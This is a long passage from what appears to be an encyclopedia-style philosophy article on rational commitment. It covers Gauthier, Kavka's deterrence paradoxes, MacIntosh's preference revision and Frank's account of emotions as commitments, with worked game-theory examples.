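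Bratman adds a "no-regret" condition: sticking to a plan against one's present ranking is rational only if, when the plan is over, one would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given it up. Someone who has resolved to stop after one drink may badly want a second, but stopping meets the condition if she will be glad of it tomorrow and would regret having gone on. Drinking the toxin fails the condition, because she would be ill for a day for nothing, when she could have poured it away, kept her million and had nothing to regret. If she can see this the night before, she again faces Kavka's difficulty of intending to do something she knows she will have no reason to do.

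Bratman's condition explains how willpower can be rational, but it does less to justify keeping a commitment made to influence a predictor. Leaving guilt aside, the hitchhiker would not later wish that he had paid. This is because the drinker's resolution protects her later interests, while the hitchhiker's promise has already got him the ride by the time he has to keep it.

### What Gauthier gave up

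Gauthier's rule about commitments treats promises and threats differently. In his example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and when one proposes to stop contributing, the other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the threat fails and the second farmer carries it out, he loses the lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have had to maintain the lane alone, but he prefers that to losing it. Carrying out the threat is therefore not rational under Gauthier's rule, and a rational person who knows this cannot sincerely make it. Someone who makes a promise to get help, and gets it, is normally better off for having made the promise, even after keeping it. This difference led Gauthier to abandon part of his earlier view, and he acknowledges that the reasoning undercuts his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

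Gauthier then makes an exception for some threats that are part of a policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money by retaliating today and still be better off than if it had never had the policy, so it can rationally retaliate. He excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the threatener would lose more by carrying out a single failed threat than the whole policy could ever gain them.

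Parfit's second coconut story is still a problem for this version. Suppose a man's policy of ignoring threats once saved his life. Even if the policy kills him today, he is better off for having had it, because without it he would have died sooner. Gauthier does let people change their minds when circumstances turn out significantly different from what they expected, and rescuers on the beach might count. But a threat-ignorer could foresee that someone might threaten him in a moment of carelessness, so the ordinary version of the accident is harder to treat as an exception.

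The rule also prevents some worthwhile promises, as one of Gauthier's examples shows. A farmer will get 5 if he and his neighbour do not help each other. If they do, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, depending on luck, an average of 6.4. His neighbour gets 9 if nobody helps, 10 if he returns her help, and 0 if she helps him and he does not. If the farmer's luck is bad, returning her help would leave him with 0 instead of 5, so by the rule he should not do it. The most he can sincerely promise is to help her if his luck is good. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, less than the 9 she gets if nobody helps. She therefore declines, and he gets 5, when an unconditional promise would have been worth 6.4 to him. A policy of keeping such promises might fix this, provided that he makes enough of them for the gains from good luck to outweigh the losses from bad luck.

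Gauthier admits that no account of reasons can guarantee that people who follow it will do best from every point in time. This weakens his case against the ordinary theory. His objection was that the farmer's beliefs about what is rational make him do worse than he might, but a follower of Gauthier's own theory will sometimes be in the same position, though less often. In a 2013 article in *Ethics*, MacIntosh goes further and argues that Gauthier's 1984 theory, which allowed threats, and his 1994 theory both end up counting the same acts as rational as the ordinary theory does. *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (2021) also defends the ordinary theory against the charge that it defeats itself, drawing on work in the philosophy of mind and action.

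### Chappell's argument with Yudkowsky's followers

In *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell takes Parfit's side against a newer opponent and distinguishes two ways a disposition can be good. A *desirable* disposition has high expected value once everything is counted, including how other people respond to it. A *rationality-enhancing* one has high expected value through the acts it leads to. A disposition that is good in one way is usually good in the other, but this can fail when people reward or punish someone simply for having the disposition.

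*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010), a post by Chappell on the forum LessWrong, uses this distinction to argue against Yudkowsky, who had written that a rational person should "never end up envying someone else's mere choices". In Yudkowsky's telling of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, and envies Irene, who took one box and left with a million. Chappell answers that Rachel does not envy Irene's *choice*, because she wishes she had been disposed to take one box, so that the million would have been there, and had then somehow taken both. The post also retells the coconut story with a man named Joe, who takes a pill to become a threat-ignorer and dies when his neighbour absent-mindedly threatens to blow them both up unless Joe shines his shoes.

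Some of the replies say that Joe took the wrong pill, or that the pill was a sensible gamble if most people who make threats are paying attention. These replies concern which disposition to acquire, and Chappell says both sides agree that acquiring a good one is valuable. Others object that nobody needs a theory that does well when demons torture people for being rational, an example from earlier in Chappell's post. Yudkowsky's followers want a theory for problems where the outcome depends on what an agent does, regardless of how it decides. That is a reasonable answer to the demon example but not to the pill example, since Joe dies because of what he does.

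A more serious reply is that a person cannot have a disposition and then act against it in the way Chappell's argument requires. If Irene was going to take both boxes, then she was never really disposed to take one, and an accurate predictor would have left the opaque box empty. On this view, it makes no sense to tell a one-boxer that she ought to take both. Another commenter answered that this argument proves too much, because it would equally show that a person firmly disposed to take both boxes never ought to take one, or that someone with a fixed horror of losses never ought to weigh them more calmly.

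Chappell answers by describing a less thorough predictor, which can read Irene's beliefs and desires accurately but not the random noise in her brain. If noise gives her an unexpected change of heart in front of the boxes and she takes both, she leaves with $1,001,000, and Chappell thinks her choice is more rational as a result. One critic objected that the being in Newcomb's problem predicts the choice itself, flukes included, so a fluke would have cost her the million. Both are right about the predictor they have in mind. An agent can be rewarded for her disposition and then act against it if the predictor reads only her character, but not if it forecasts her act with perfect accuracy. Even in the second case, a causal decision theorist will say that the boxes are already full or empty when she chooses.

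Chappell also suggests that the two sides may be working on different projects. Someone building a creature wants to know which decision procedure will serve it best, however we judge its particular decisions. Chappell wants to know which particular acts are rational and why, even if nobody can reliably perform them.

### What is still in dispute

Parfit's examples show that acting on a disposition can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire it. Gauthier can still make a narrower claim about intentions. Suppose an agent had good reason to commit herself, everything has turned out as she expected, and she is better off, even after keeping her word, than if she had never given it. Gauthier thinks her commitment gives her sufficient reason to keep it. Parfit and Kavka think she has no such reason if she gains nothing from keeping it now. They would say the same about the hitchhiker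 paying the $1,000.

The disagreement also matters in practice, because an agent's view of her future reasons may affect what she can sincerely intend now. If Gauthier is right, the hitchhiker can sincerely decide to pay the driver. If Kavka is right, a hitchhiker who knows he will have no reason to pay cannot form that intention just by deciding to. He needs something else to get the ride, such as security he can leave with the driver, a habit of honesty too strong to break once he is in town, or a real desire to keep his word.

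## Can a rational agent change what it wants instead?

The traveller at the cash machine would pay willingly if he cared more about keeping his word than about $1,000. MacIntosh argues that the ordinary theory of rational action already requires an agent in this position to acquire such preferences. He therefore leaves the theory unchanged, whereas Gauthier had revised it so that acts against the agent's preferences could count as rational.

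The argument starts from the fact that wanting something has effects of its own, because other people respond to what an agent wants. An agent may therefore get more of what it wants now by coming to want something else. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, turns this into a test. A set of preferences P is rational to have only if no other set would do more to bring about what P itself favours. If V(X) is the expected value, *measured by P*, of having preferences X, then P passes when

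V(P) ≥ V(X) for every other set X that the agent could have.

If P fails, the agent should adopt the set that does best by P's standard, and from then on act on the new set.

In MacIntosh's simplest example, you have no marbles and want as many as possible, while I have plenty but am tired of guarding them from you. I offer you five if you come to want exactly five, since you would then have no reason to steal the rest. If you still want as many as possible, you get none. Your original preference ranks five marbles above none, so it fails the test.

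In the marbles case, the wanting itself is the means. This differs from the familiar case of a student who comes to want good grades because the grades are a means to getting into graduate school, which she wants.

### Revising preferences for a prisoner's dilemma

Each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would most like to exploit the other, then for both to cooperate, then for both to defect, and would least like to be exploited. MacIntosh lets the players revise their preferences and then read each other's before they secretly choose whether to cooperate. If neither revises anything, both defect and get their third-best outcome.

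Changing one's preferences to rank mutual cooperation first is not enough to secure cooperation. Suppose a player values mutual cooperation at 40, defecting while the other cooperates at 30, mutual defection at 20, and cooperating while the other defects at 10. If she thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating and defecting each have an expected value of 25. She should cooperate only if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to do so, and the other player has the same problem.

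MacIntosh therefore recommends a more detailed ranking.

| Rank | What the revised player prefers |
|---|---|
| 1 | To defect against anyone she knows has defected or probably will, anyone who always cooperates, and anyone who always defects |
| 2 | That both players cooperate |
| 3 | To cooperate with anyone who chooses as if ranks 1 and 2 were their own top two preferences, unless she expects them to defect |
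| 4 | To defect while such a person cooperates |
| 5 | To cooperate while the other player defects |

When two players with this ranking meet, neither can satisfy rank 1, because the other is not the kind of person it describes. Defecting would bring a player rank 4 at best. Cooperating satisfies rank 3 and will probably bring about rank 2 as well, since the other player has the same reasons. Both therefore cooperate and get the outcome that each originally ranked second. (The list does not say what to make of a suitable partner who defects by accident, a case that seems to fall under both rank 3 and rank 5.)

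A revised player still defects against people who have not revised, so she does no worse against them than before. She also exploits anyone who always cooperates, because her original preferences favour this and that person will cooperate anyway. MacIntosh offers the theory as a defence of morality, but most people would not call it moral to exploit someone for cooperating unconditionally.

### The circle in conditional preferences

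A simpler preference would be to cooperate with anyone who has this same preference. But then whether Ann wants to cooperate with Ben depends on whether Ben wants to cooperate with Ann, which depends on what Ann wants, so neither of them has a definite preference yet.

MacIntosh breaks the circle by wording rank 3 so that it identifies suitable partners by ranks 1 and 2 alone. Those ranks concern what people do and whether they always do it, and do not mention anyone's rank 3. Ann's preferences can therefore be fully specified without first referring to Ben's.

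MacIntosh wants to avoid two other kinds of waiting. Ann does not have to wait for Ben to revise his preferences, because revising hers does not hurt her even if he never revises his. She also does not have to wait to learn what Ben will do, because his preferences already give her a reason to cooperate.

The last of these claims is less secure, because under rank 1 each player defects against anyone who will probably defect. If Ann and Ben suspected each other, both would defect, and both suspicions would be correct. MacIntosh intends this clause for partners who make mistakes or act irrationally, and two players who don't suspect each other have good reason to cooperate. But they have to start without suspicion, so MacIntosh has not entirely escaped the problem Mintoff found in Gauthier's theory, where two cooperative people may each wait for the other.

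### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is a harder test because the agent must come to want something terrible. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. A sincere threat would very likely work. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

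Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Without a sincere intention to retaliate, the chance of attack is 50%, and with one it is 5%. The intention then reduces expected deaths from 50 million to 10 million (5% of 200 million). When the two harms are equal, as here, the intention reduces expected deaths if it cuts the chance of attack by more than half. Kavka at first required only that the threatened harm be roughly similar to the harm of the attack, or smaller, but later required that the probabilities and harms together substantially favour having the intention.

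The first of Kavka's three paradoxical conclusions is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention does good by preventing the situation in which we would carry it out.

The second is that a rational and morally good person cannot form this intention. To be good, she must treat conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, but if she does so and is still disposed to retaliate, she is not rational. Kavka later raised the same difficulty in his toxin puzzle, which does not involve morality.

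Third, it follows that it may be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself. She cannot do this just by resolving to retaliate, so she would need something like a re-education programme that changed her values. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Strategists had already suggested handing control of the weapons to someone known to be vengeful, or to an automatic machine. Kavka adds that a defender who has neither can make her future self vengeful instead.

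The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, because a justified sacrifice would leave it intact. Kavka answers that a person may do nothing wrong in starting a process that later makes her worse. One might also object that bluffing is more likely to succeed than self-corruption, but Kavka replies that a person can bluff while trying to change. If a leader is already vengeful enough to retaliate, the same argument implies that it would be wrong for him to reform.

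Kavka compares three people who face this choice. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, another corrupts himself and prevents it, and a third sincerely tries to corrupt himself but is too good to succeed. Kavka suspects that we admire the third most. But the third man protects no one if the enemy can see that he has failed.

Lewis (1984) takes Kavka's side in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. He discusses good people who make themselves vengeful to save their country, and thinks we can say they were good first and evil afterwards, without needing a single verdict on them. He thinks people would more likely just stop trying to improve. He also denies that the paradox has anything to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised.

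### Gauthier's solution and MacIntosh's amendment

Gauthier (1984) tries to show that retaliating would itself be rational. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the reasoning for a leader who wants only to minimize total harm. Intending to retaliate gives her the best expected result, so it is rational to intend it. But a rational person cannot intend to do something irrational, so retaliating must be rational too. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly holds that someone who may legitimately make a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

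The philosopher Mark Vorobej answered with the objection that MacIntosh makes about cooperation. He argued that after an attack, the best disposition is *not* to retaliate, so by Gauthier's own principle it was irrational to intend to retaliate. Gauthier thinks this counts the disadvantages of retaliation twice, because the leader already considered them when she adopted the policy. MacIntosh replies that she could weigh them against the chance of preventing an attack then, but that chance is gone once the attack has happened.

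MacIntosh's amendment is that the leader should change what she wants. She starts out wanting the least possible harm in all circumstances. Before any attack, she should come to want this only if the enemy does not attack, and to want above all to retaliate if the enemy does. Changing her preference serves her original one because it makes an attack less likely. If the enemy attacks anyway, she retaliates because she wants to, so she never acts against the preferences she has at the time.

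Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote. If an intention consists partly of desire, then a person who implants an intention in herself also implants a desire, which she will satisfy by carrying out the intention. Lewis replies that if the new desire does not fit with her others, satisfying it does not serve her desires as a whole. MacIntosh accepts this and concludes that the leader must revise her entire ranking, putting retaliation after an attack above everything else. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, adds that the leader can still oppose all other harm, so she need not become "a total monster".

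This is a reasonable answer to Lewis about consistency, but it does not solve Kavka's moral problem. Kavka's example of a corrupted person is someone who prefers retribution to the vital interests of innocent people, and MacIntosh's leader has that preference after an attack. If the moral reasons against retaliating do not depend on what she wants, retaliating is just as wrong after her preferences have changed. MacIntosh concedes in *Retaliation Rationalized* that the new preference may be mad "in some moral sense", though he doubts it. His argument there concerns only instrumental rationality, meaning how well an agent's choices serve whatever ends it has.

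### Wanting something because wanting it pays

A reward for wanting something gives an agent a reason to wish that she wanted it, but it is less clear that the reward can make her want it. MacIntosh thinks it can. A rational person's beliefs change when she gets new evidence, and she comes to want the means to her ends as soon as she recognises them. In the same way, MacIntosh argues, a fully rational person's desires would change automatically once she saw that different desires would better serve the ones she has. The 2013 paper describes imaginary people like this and concludes that nothing about them is irrational. They might pity the rest of us because we cannot make useful threats and promises so easily.

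The comparison with belief may count against MacIntosh. Evidence changes a belief because it bears on whether the belief is true, which a cash prize for believing it does not. As Parfit suspected, people cannot easily believe something just because it would be useful. Wanting five marbles because someone will reward you for wanting them seems more like believing something for a prize than like responding to evidence. MacIntosh's imaginary people show that such flexible desires would be useful, but this does not make the rest of us irrational for lacking them.

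MacIntosh also allows for slower methods, such as pills, conditioning, hypnotherapy and keeping different company, though most of these would come too late for the hitchhiker. Gauthier considered it a dodge to change the situation so that keeping one's word becomes the best option, and he expected that doing so would nearly always leave the agent worse off than giving a sincere assurance. His objection is fair if people can give sincere assurances without changing what they want, but Kavka denies that they can.

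MacIntosh also uses the hypnotist to argue against Gauthier's later theory, under which the leader must not intend to retaliate. Visiting a hypnotist who could make her vengeful would improve her life, so under the theory she should go. The theory would then imply that she should acquire an intention she must not have, which MacIntosh calls a contradiction. Lewis would disagree, because he judges acquiring an intention separately from the act intended. On his view, a theory can consistently imply both that she should visit the hypnotist and that she should not retaliate.

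### Why the new agent does not change back

Gauthier's cooperator has a reason to drop her disposition once the other person has acted, but MacIntosh's does not. A traveller who has come to value keeping his word sees no advantage in becoming greedy again when he reaches town, because he would then fail to do what he now most wants. The driver can therefore trust him to pay without supposing that anything forces him to. This is the main strength of MacIntosh's proposal, but it requires the new preference to outweigh the old one. If the traveller still wants the $1,000 more, he has the same reason to break his promise as before.

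New preferences can also fail the test later. MacIntosh imagines a paternalist who will not let the leader retaliate after an attack, but offers to retaliate for her if she becomes a pacifist. Because she now wants retaliation above all, she should become a pacifist. Ordinarily, nobody makes such an offer, so she has no reason to change.

She may also hold back if she learns that no threat could have made this enemy less likely to attack. The 2013 paper suggests that her new desire concerns only attackers whom a threat might have influenced. But an enemy can be open to deterrence and still attack. In the example above, the threat has a 5% chance of failing, and if it fails, another 100 million people die. A leader with MacIntosh's new preferences would see no reason to change her mind once the threat had failed, though one who had only resolved to retaliate might.

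### Whose preferences count

MacIntosh judges a change in preferences by the preferences the agent has when she makes it. This rules out some easy ways of becoming satisfied. If someone facing prison came to love cooperating unconditionally, she would be delighted whatever the other player did. But MacIntosh argues that the change would not get her the shorter sentence she wants now.

The same rule has a stranger result in a second marbles case. You want as many marbles as possible, and I will give you five only if you come to *hate* marbles, at which point I will force them on you. MacIntosh thinks you should accept because you will end up with more marbles, which is what you want now, even though you will be unhappy about having them once you hate marbles.

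MacIntosh defends this by distinguishing between satisfying a preference and enjoying the result. A parent who buys life insurance wants her family to be secure after her death, although she will not be there to enjoy it. Buying the insurance for this reason would be irrational if it were rational to pursue only what we will still want when we get it. MacIntosh concludes that rational agents aim to bring about what they want now, whether or not they will still want it when it happens.

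The insurance example shows that people can rationally pursue things they will never enjoy. But unlike the dead parent, the person who has come to hate marbles is still there to mind what happens. MacIntosh replies that nobody can choose by present and future preferences at once when they conflict. A young man who wants to spend all his money on films, but will wish at fifty that he had bought a house, would have to rank films above the house and the house above films. Yet it seems he could give each preference some weight and form a single ranking, as people do when they balance their own interests against a friend's.

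MacIntosh allows future happiness to count if the agent cares about it now. Most people do, so they would have a reason to refuse the second marbles offer. This concern also limits how far they should change their preferences to influence a predictor.

### Whether the same agent survives

If an agent *is* its present preferences, it cannot benefit from replacing them, because it would no longer exist. MacIntosh considers an extreme case in which Christ, who wants as little harm as possible, can prevent an attack only by acquiring the values of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. MacIntosh argues that Christ would survive the change, because his new values would develop rationally from his old ones, much as a person's beliefs develop in response to evidence. He argues that Christ would not survive if someone rewired his brain against his will, even if the resulting values were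 the same.

This account fits a change made through the agent's own reasoning better than one produced by a pill. The person who takes the pill has a good reason to take it, but the pill then changes her brain without further reasoning on her part. MacIntosh could say that her decision to take it is enough to connect her old and new values. Then, of two people with identical brains and identical new values, one could have survived the change and the other not, because only the first took the pill willingly.

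How much it matters whether the agent survives the change depends on what the agent originally wanted. An agent who wants to own five marbles must still exist to own them. A leader who wants to prevent an attack can succeed even if the change replaces her with a different, vengeful person, as long as the enemy believes that person would retaliate.

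## How can an emotion work as a partial commitment?

MacIntosh's leader reasons her way to new preferences before anyone attacks. Anger also makes a person want revenge more than money or safety, but without reasoning. In the 1980s several economists proposed that anger is useful because people avoid provoking someone who will retaliate even at a loss.

Jack Hirshleifer set out the theory in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) modelled people whose tastes bind them to acts that will later seem unattractive. Frank's example is blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but in dealings that depend on trust, it helps a person if others know that he blushes. Parfit's traveller blushed but was not honest, so blushing only harmed him.

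### Changing the payoffs at the moment of choice

*Passions within Reason* (Frank, 1988) gives a fuller account, beginning with an example in which Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. If Smith steals it and Jones goes to court, Jones will get it back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but Jones will lose $300 in earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to make an example of Smith. Suing would leave him $100 worse off, so if Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. But if he knows that the theft would make Jones angry enough to give up $100 for justice, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to go to court.

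Anger makes a person want revenge more, even when taking it would harm him, and guilt makes profitable cheating less attractive. Either way, he does what he most wants at the time, as the ordinary theory of choice recommends. Frank calls such behaviour irrational, but only because he uses "rational" and "self-interested" to mean the same thing.

Frank compares a feeling to a tax on ignoring it. A hungry person can go without food, but he stays hungry. Someone who lets an injustice pass can avoid what he would lose by taking revenge, but he goes on resenting the injustice. A feeling therefore makes an act more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because people can choose to put up with the feeling.

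The worse someone would feel about breaking a commitment, the more the commitment can achieve. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, adapts Schelling's bet to a buyer who publicly announces that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a car worth $20,000 to him. If everyone knows he could not bear the shame of going back on his word, he gets the car for $16,000. But suppose the shame would be only as bad as losing $2,000. He would still gain by paying any price below $18,000, and a dealer who knew this could hold out for nearly that much.

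### Moving the act, being visible and being hard to fake

An emotion can make a threat or promise credible only if it affects what the person does, other people can detect it, and it is hard to fake.

An emotion has to be strong enough at the moment of acting to affect what the person does. Collins (2012) notes in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that emotions are especially important for people who care much more about the present than the future. Such a person may ignore the damage cheating will do to his reputation next year, but he can still feel guilty today.

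Frank saw his work on how others detect these feelings as his main contribution, because earlier writers had not dealt with the question. People judge one another's feelings from posture, breathing, tone of voice, sweating and facial expression. Frank recalls a rally in Berkeley where an Irish setter easily found the one person in the crowd who would not retaliate, a young man sitting blank-faced under the influence of some drug. The dog walked up to him and urinated on his back, and the man did not move.

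Frank also asks readers to imagine losing an envelope containing $1,000 and their name, and to think of someone outside the family who would certainly return it. Most people can name someone. They cannot have learned this from experience, because if that person had kept such an envelope before, they would never have found out. They are confident because they think that person would feel terrible about keeping it. Their confidence may be misplaced, as Frank admits, but a forecast can be useful without being certain, just as it helps people planning a day outdoors to know there is a 20% chance of rain.

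If anyone could easily imitate a feeling, observers would stop relying on it. Pinker points out that a polite smile and a smile of real pleasure use different muscles, and that only the polite one is under voluntary control. He suggests that evolution tied emotions to blushing, trembling and sweating because people cannot easily produce these at will, though he calls this explanation unproven. Collins doubts that faking is very hard, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Frank accepts that some fakers will always succeed, and argues that they can coexist with honest people in a stable mixture.

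### An ultimatum over $10

The ultimatum game shows how far anger can commit someone. A proposer offers a responder *x* dollars out of $10. If she accepts, she gets *x* and he keeps the rest, but if she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this will offer her as little as he can.

Now suppose that offers below $5 make her angry, and that rejecting one gives her a satisfaction worth *a* dollars for every dollar by which it falls short of $5. Rejecting is then worth *a*(5 − *x*) to her, and accepting is worth *x*. She rejects the offer when

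*a*(5 − *x*) > *x*

Rearranging this gives 5*a* > (1 + *a*)*x*, so the lowest offer she will accept is 5*a*/(1 + *a*).

| Strength of anger (*a*) | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above $0 |
| 0.25 | $1.00 |
| 1 | $2.50 |
| 4 | $4.00 |
| 9 | $4.50 |
| 99 | $4.95 |

A moderate temper gets the responder most of what anger can gain her here. Raising *a* from 0 to 1 is worth $2.50 to her if the proposer knows about it, while raising it from 9 to 99 is worth only another 45 cents. No amount of anger gets her all the way to $5, because the insult shrinks as the offer approaches $5, while the money she would lose by rejecting it does not. At $4.90, a responder with *a* = 4 would get 40 cents' worth of satisfaction from a rejection that cost her $4.90.

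This calculation assumes that her anger depends only on the offer. In the richer model of *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019), anger comes from frustration and can depend on whom a player blames. Frustration depends on what the player expected, so an offer of $3 might enrage someone who expected half but satisfy someone who expected $1.

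### When the proposer is unsure

The proposer usually has to guess whether the responder has a temper. Suppose he thinks she is angry, with *a* = 4, with probability *p*, and otherwise cares only about money. Offers must be in whole dollars. If he offers $4, she accepts either way and he keeps $6. If he offers $1, he keeps $9 when she is calm and gets nothing when she is angry, so he can expect 9(1 − *p*) dollars. Offering $4 is better for him when

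6 > 9(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3

The more a responder demands, the higher *p* must be before the proposer meets her demand. If the angry type had *a* = 1, she would accept $3, and the proposer would do best to offer it once *p* exceeded 2/9. If she were bound to reject anything below $5, he would offer $5 only when *p* exceeded 4/9.

If the proposer doubts an angry responder and offers her $1, she rejects it, whereas a calm responder would have taken it. By her own measure she has done well, since rejecting the offer gives her satisfaction worth $16. But Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, argues that an emotion has to bring material gains as well as good feelings to survive in competition with self-interested people. By that standard, her anger has left her $1 worse off.

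Anger also brings her no material advantage if the proposer treats everyone alike. If he suspects all responders enough to offer them $4, the calm ones get $4 too. Her anger helps her materially only if it makes him suspect her more than he suspects other people.

Suppose one responder in five is angry, and that 60% of angry responders and 20% of calm ones have flushed faces. Among the flushed, 3 in 7 are angry, which is more than the third needed to make a $4 offer worthwhile, so the proposer offers them $4. Among the rest, only 1 in 9 is angry, so he offers them $1. An angry responder gets $4 if she flushes and nothing if she doesn't, because she rejects the $1, so she averages $2.40. A calm responder gets $4 a fifth of the time and $1 otherwise, an average of $1.60. Her temper therefore earns the angry responder 80 cents more on average, even though the proposer often misreads it. If calm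 people flushed just as often as angry ones, he would offer everyone $1, and her temper would cost her a dollar. In one experiment by Reed and DeScioli (2017), described in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, an angry face raised offers when the responder demanded 70% of the money, but not when she demanded half.

### Guilt as a price

Guilt commits the hitchhiker to paying the driver, but only up to a limit. If he would feel as bad about cheating the driver as about losing $1,500, he will pay a promised $1,000 but not $5,000, so he cannot sincerely promise $5,000. This protects him from a driver who reads faces well and would otherwise demand everything he owns. But if the driver will not make the trip for less than $2,000, the hitchhiker is left in the desert.

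*Why do people keep their promises* (Del Corral, 2015) reviews a more general form of this difficulty. The greater the temptation to cheat, the more people need a commitment, and the less reason others have to believe it. Guilt helps only when it outweighs the temptation. Frank similarly observes that a person who would return a lost envelope containing $1,000 without hesitation might keep one containing $50,000.

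The traveller's guilt about not paying may also depend on how much the driver expected to get. In *Guilt in Games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) subtract guilt from a person's material payoff, calculating it as his sensitivity to guilt multiplied by how far he lets the other person down. Suppose the traveller's sensitivity is 1.3. If the driver was 90% sure of getting the $1,000, he expected $900 on average, so cheating him brings guilt worth $1,170, and the traveller pays. If the driver was only 60% sure, he expected $600, so the guilt is worth $780, and the traveller keeps the money. If the traveller knows how much the driver trusted him, greater trust can therefore make him more likely to pay.

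If the passenger's guilt is strong enough to make him pay, he hardly feels it. With weaker guilt, he keeps the money and feels guilty anyway, which does the driver no good. When Kaplow and Shavell (2007) ask what moral rules would be best for society, they accordingly count as drawbacks both the effort of instilling moral feelings in people and the discomfort of having them.

### How much control people have

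People can rarely become angry or guilty just by deciding to. Pinker thinks this makes emotions convincing, and uses romantic love as an example. Someone who chose a partner by calculation might leave after meeting a better one. Pinker argues that someone in love did not decide to feel that way "and so cannot decide not to have" the feeling.

That does not follow, because people can choose to start things that they cannot then stop. The man in Schelling's Case decided to take the drug, but after taking it he could not decide to be sane. Method actors, whom Pinker also mentions, bring on real emotions by remembering intense experiences. If a responder could make herself furious in this way and then could not calm down, the proposer would have good reason to take her anger seriously.

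An emotion would fail as a commitment if the person could switch it off at will. Suppose the responder could drop her anger whenever it would cost her money. The proposer would offer $1, expecting her to calm down and take it. Similarly, if the traveller could shed his guilt at the cash machine, the driver would have no reason to expect the $1,000, even if he could see that the traveller felt guilty about cheating.

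A person completely taken over by anger does not want to calm down. While her anger lasts, she would rather reject $1 than accept it, just as MacIntosh's leader sees no reason to give up her new preferences after an attack. But people are often angry and aware of the cost at the same time, and may wish they could let the matter go. Their anger commits them to rejecting the $1 only if they cannot end it just by wishing to.

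The philosopher Robert Solomon took the opposite view of emotions in general. In *Emotion and Choice*, he argues that emotions do not simply happen to us, that phrases such as "struck by jealousy" are misleading, and that we choose an emotion much as we choose a course of action. He mentions the difference between getting angry and being angry but sets it aside, though it matters for commitment. Anger that people chose to enter could still commit them, provided they could not leave it as easily. If they could choose at every moment whether to stay angry, a predictor would have to forecast that choice too, and anger would add nothing to their credibility.

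People have more control over the feelings they are *likely* to have. Frank suggests that someone who tips in a distant city, where he will never see the waiter again, is strengthening his own habit of honesty. No one would notice if he cheated the waiter, but people might notice the resulting change in his character. Frank once felt like a fool for paying his taxes while so many other people openly evaded theirs, but he came to think of paying them in the same way. He admits he does not know whether the benefits exceed the money he could safely keep from the government.

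A $10 tip to a waiter one will never meet again could conceivably pay for itself. If looking honest could win someone a business partnership worth $50,000, the tip would only have to raise his chances by 0.02 percentage points. But nobody can measure such a small effect, and a person might be honest with partners without tipping waiters he will never meet again.

People can help a feeling last by arranging their surroundings. Fessler and Quintelier's *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* describes an alcoholic who has been demoted for drinking at work. He expects his shame to fade, so he sticks the demotion letter to his liquor cabinet. He could also join a support group whose members will remind him of past failures and of why he wanted to stop. Fessler and Quintelier reserve the term "commitment device" for deliberate actions like these, because applying it to emotions would split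 a person into one self who plans and another who feels. Their usage is tidier, but a commitment in the sense used here only has to make an act more certain, and a spontaneous feeling can do that.

Someone who thinks of herself as honest has an extra reason to pay the driver, because she would think less of herself if she kept the $1,000. Frank thinks that people's beliefs about human nature also affect what they try to become and what they teach their children. He worries that people who expect everyone to be selfish grow ashamed of their better impulses.

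### Emotions compared with full binding

Pinker likens passion to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. He argues that righteous anger deters people if it is uncontrollable and unaffected by the downsides of revenge. In Reed and DeScioli's account, however, emotions depend on how the benefits of acting compare with the downsides. A starving hunter, for instance, is less afraid of dangerous prey. Frank's comparison with a tax and the angry responder, who rejects $3 but accepts $4.50, both fit this second account better.

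Because feelings respond to costs, higher stakes can overwhelm them. In the formula above, a responder with *a* = 4 holds out for 40% of any sum. But suppose revenge is never worth more than $50 to her. She would still hold out for 40% of $10, but if the sum were $10,000, she would accept any offer above $50. A responder bound to insist on half of the $10,000 would turn down $4,999. She would get $5,000 if the proposer knew she was bound, but she could lose nearly that much if he didn't.

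The same flexibility would have helped Parfit's threat-ignorer. If he had merely been stubborn, he would probably have handed over the coconut once he saw that he would otherwise die. But then the other man could have enslaved him by threatening to set off the bomb, and he had become a threat-ignorer to prevent that.

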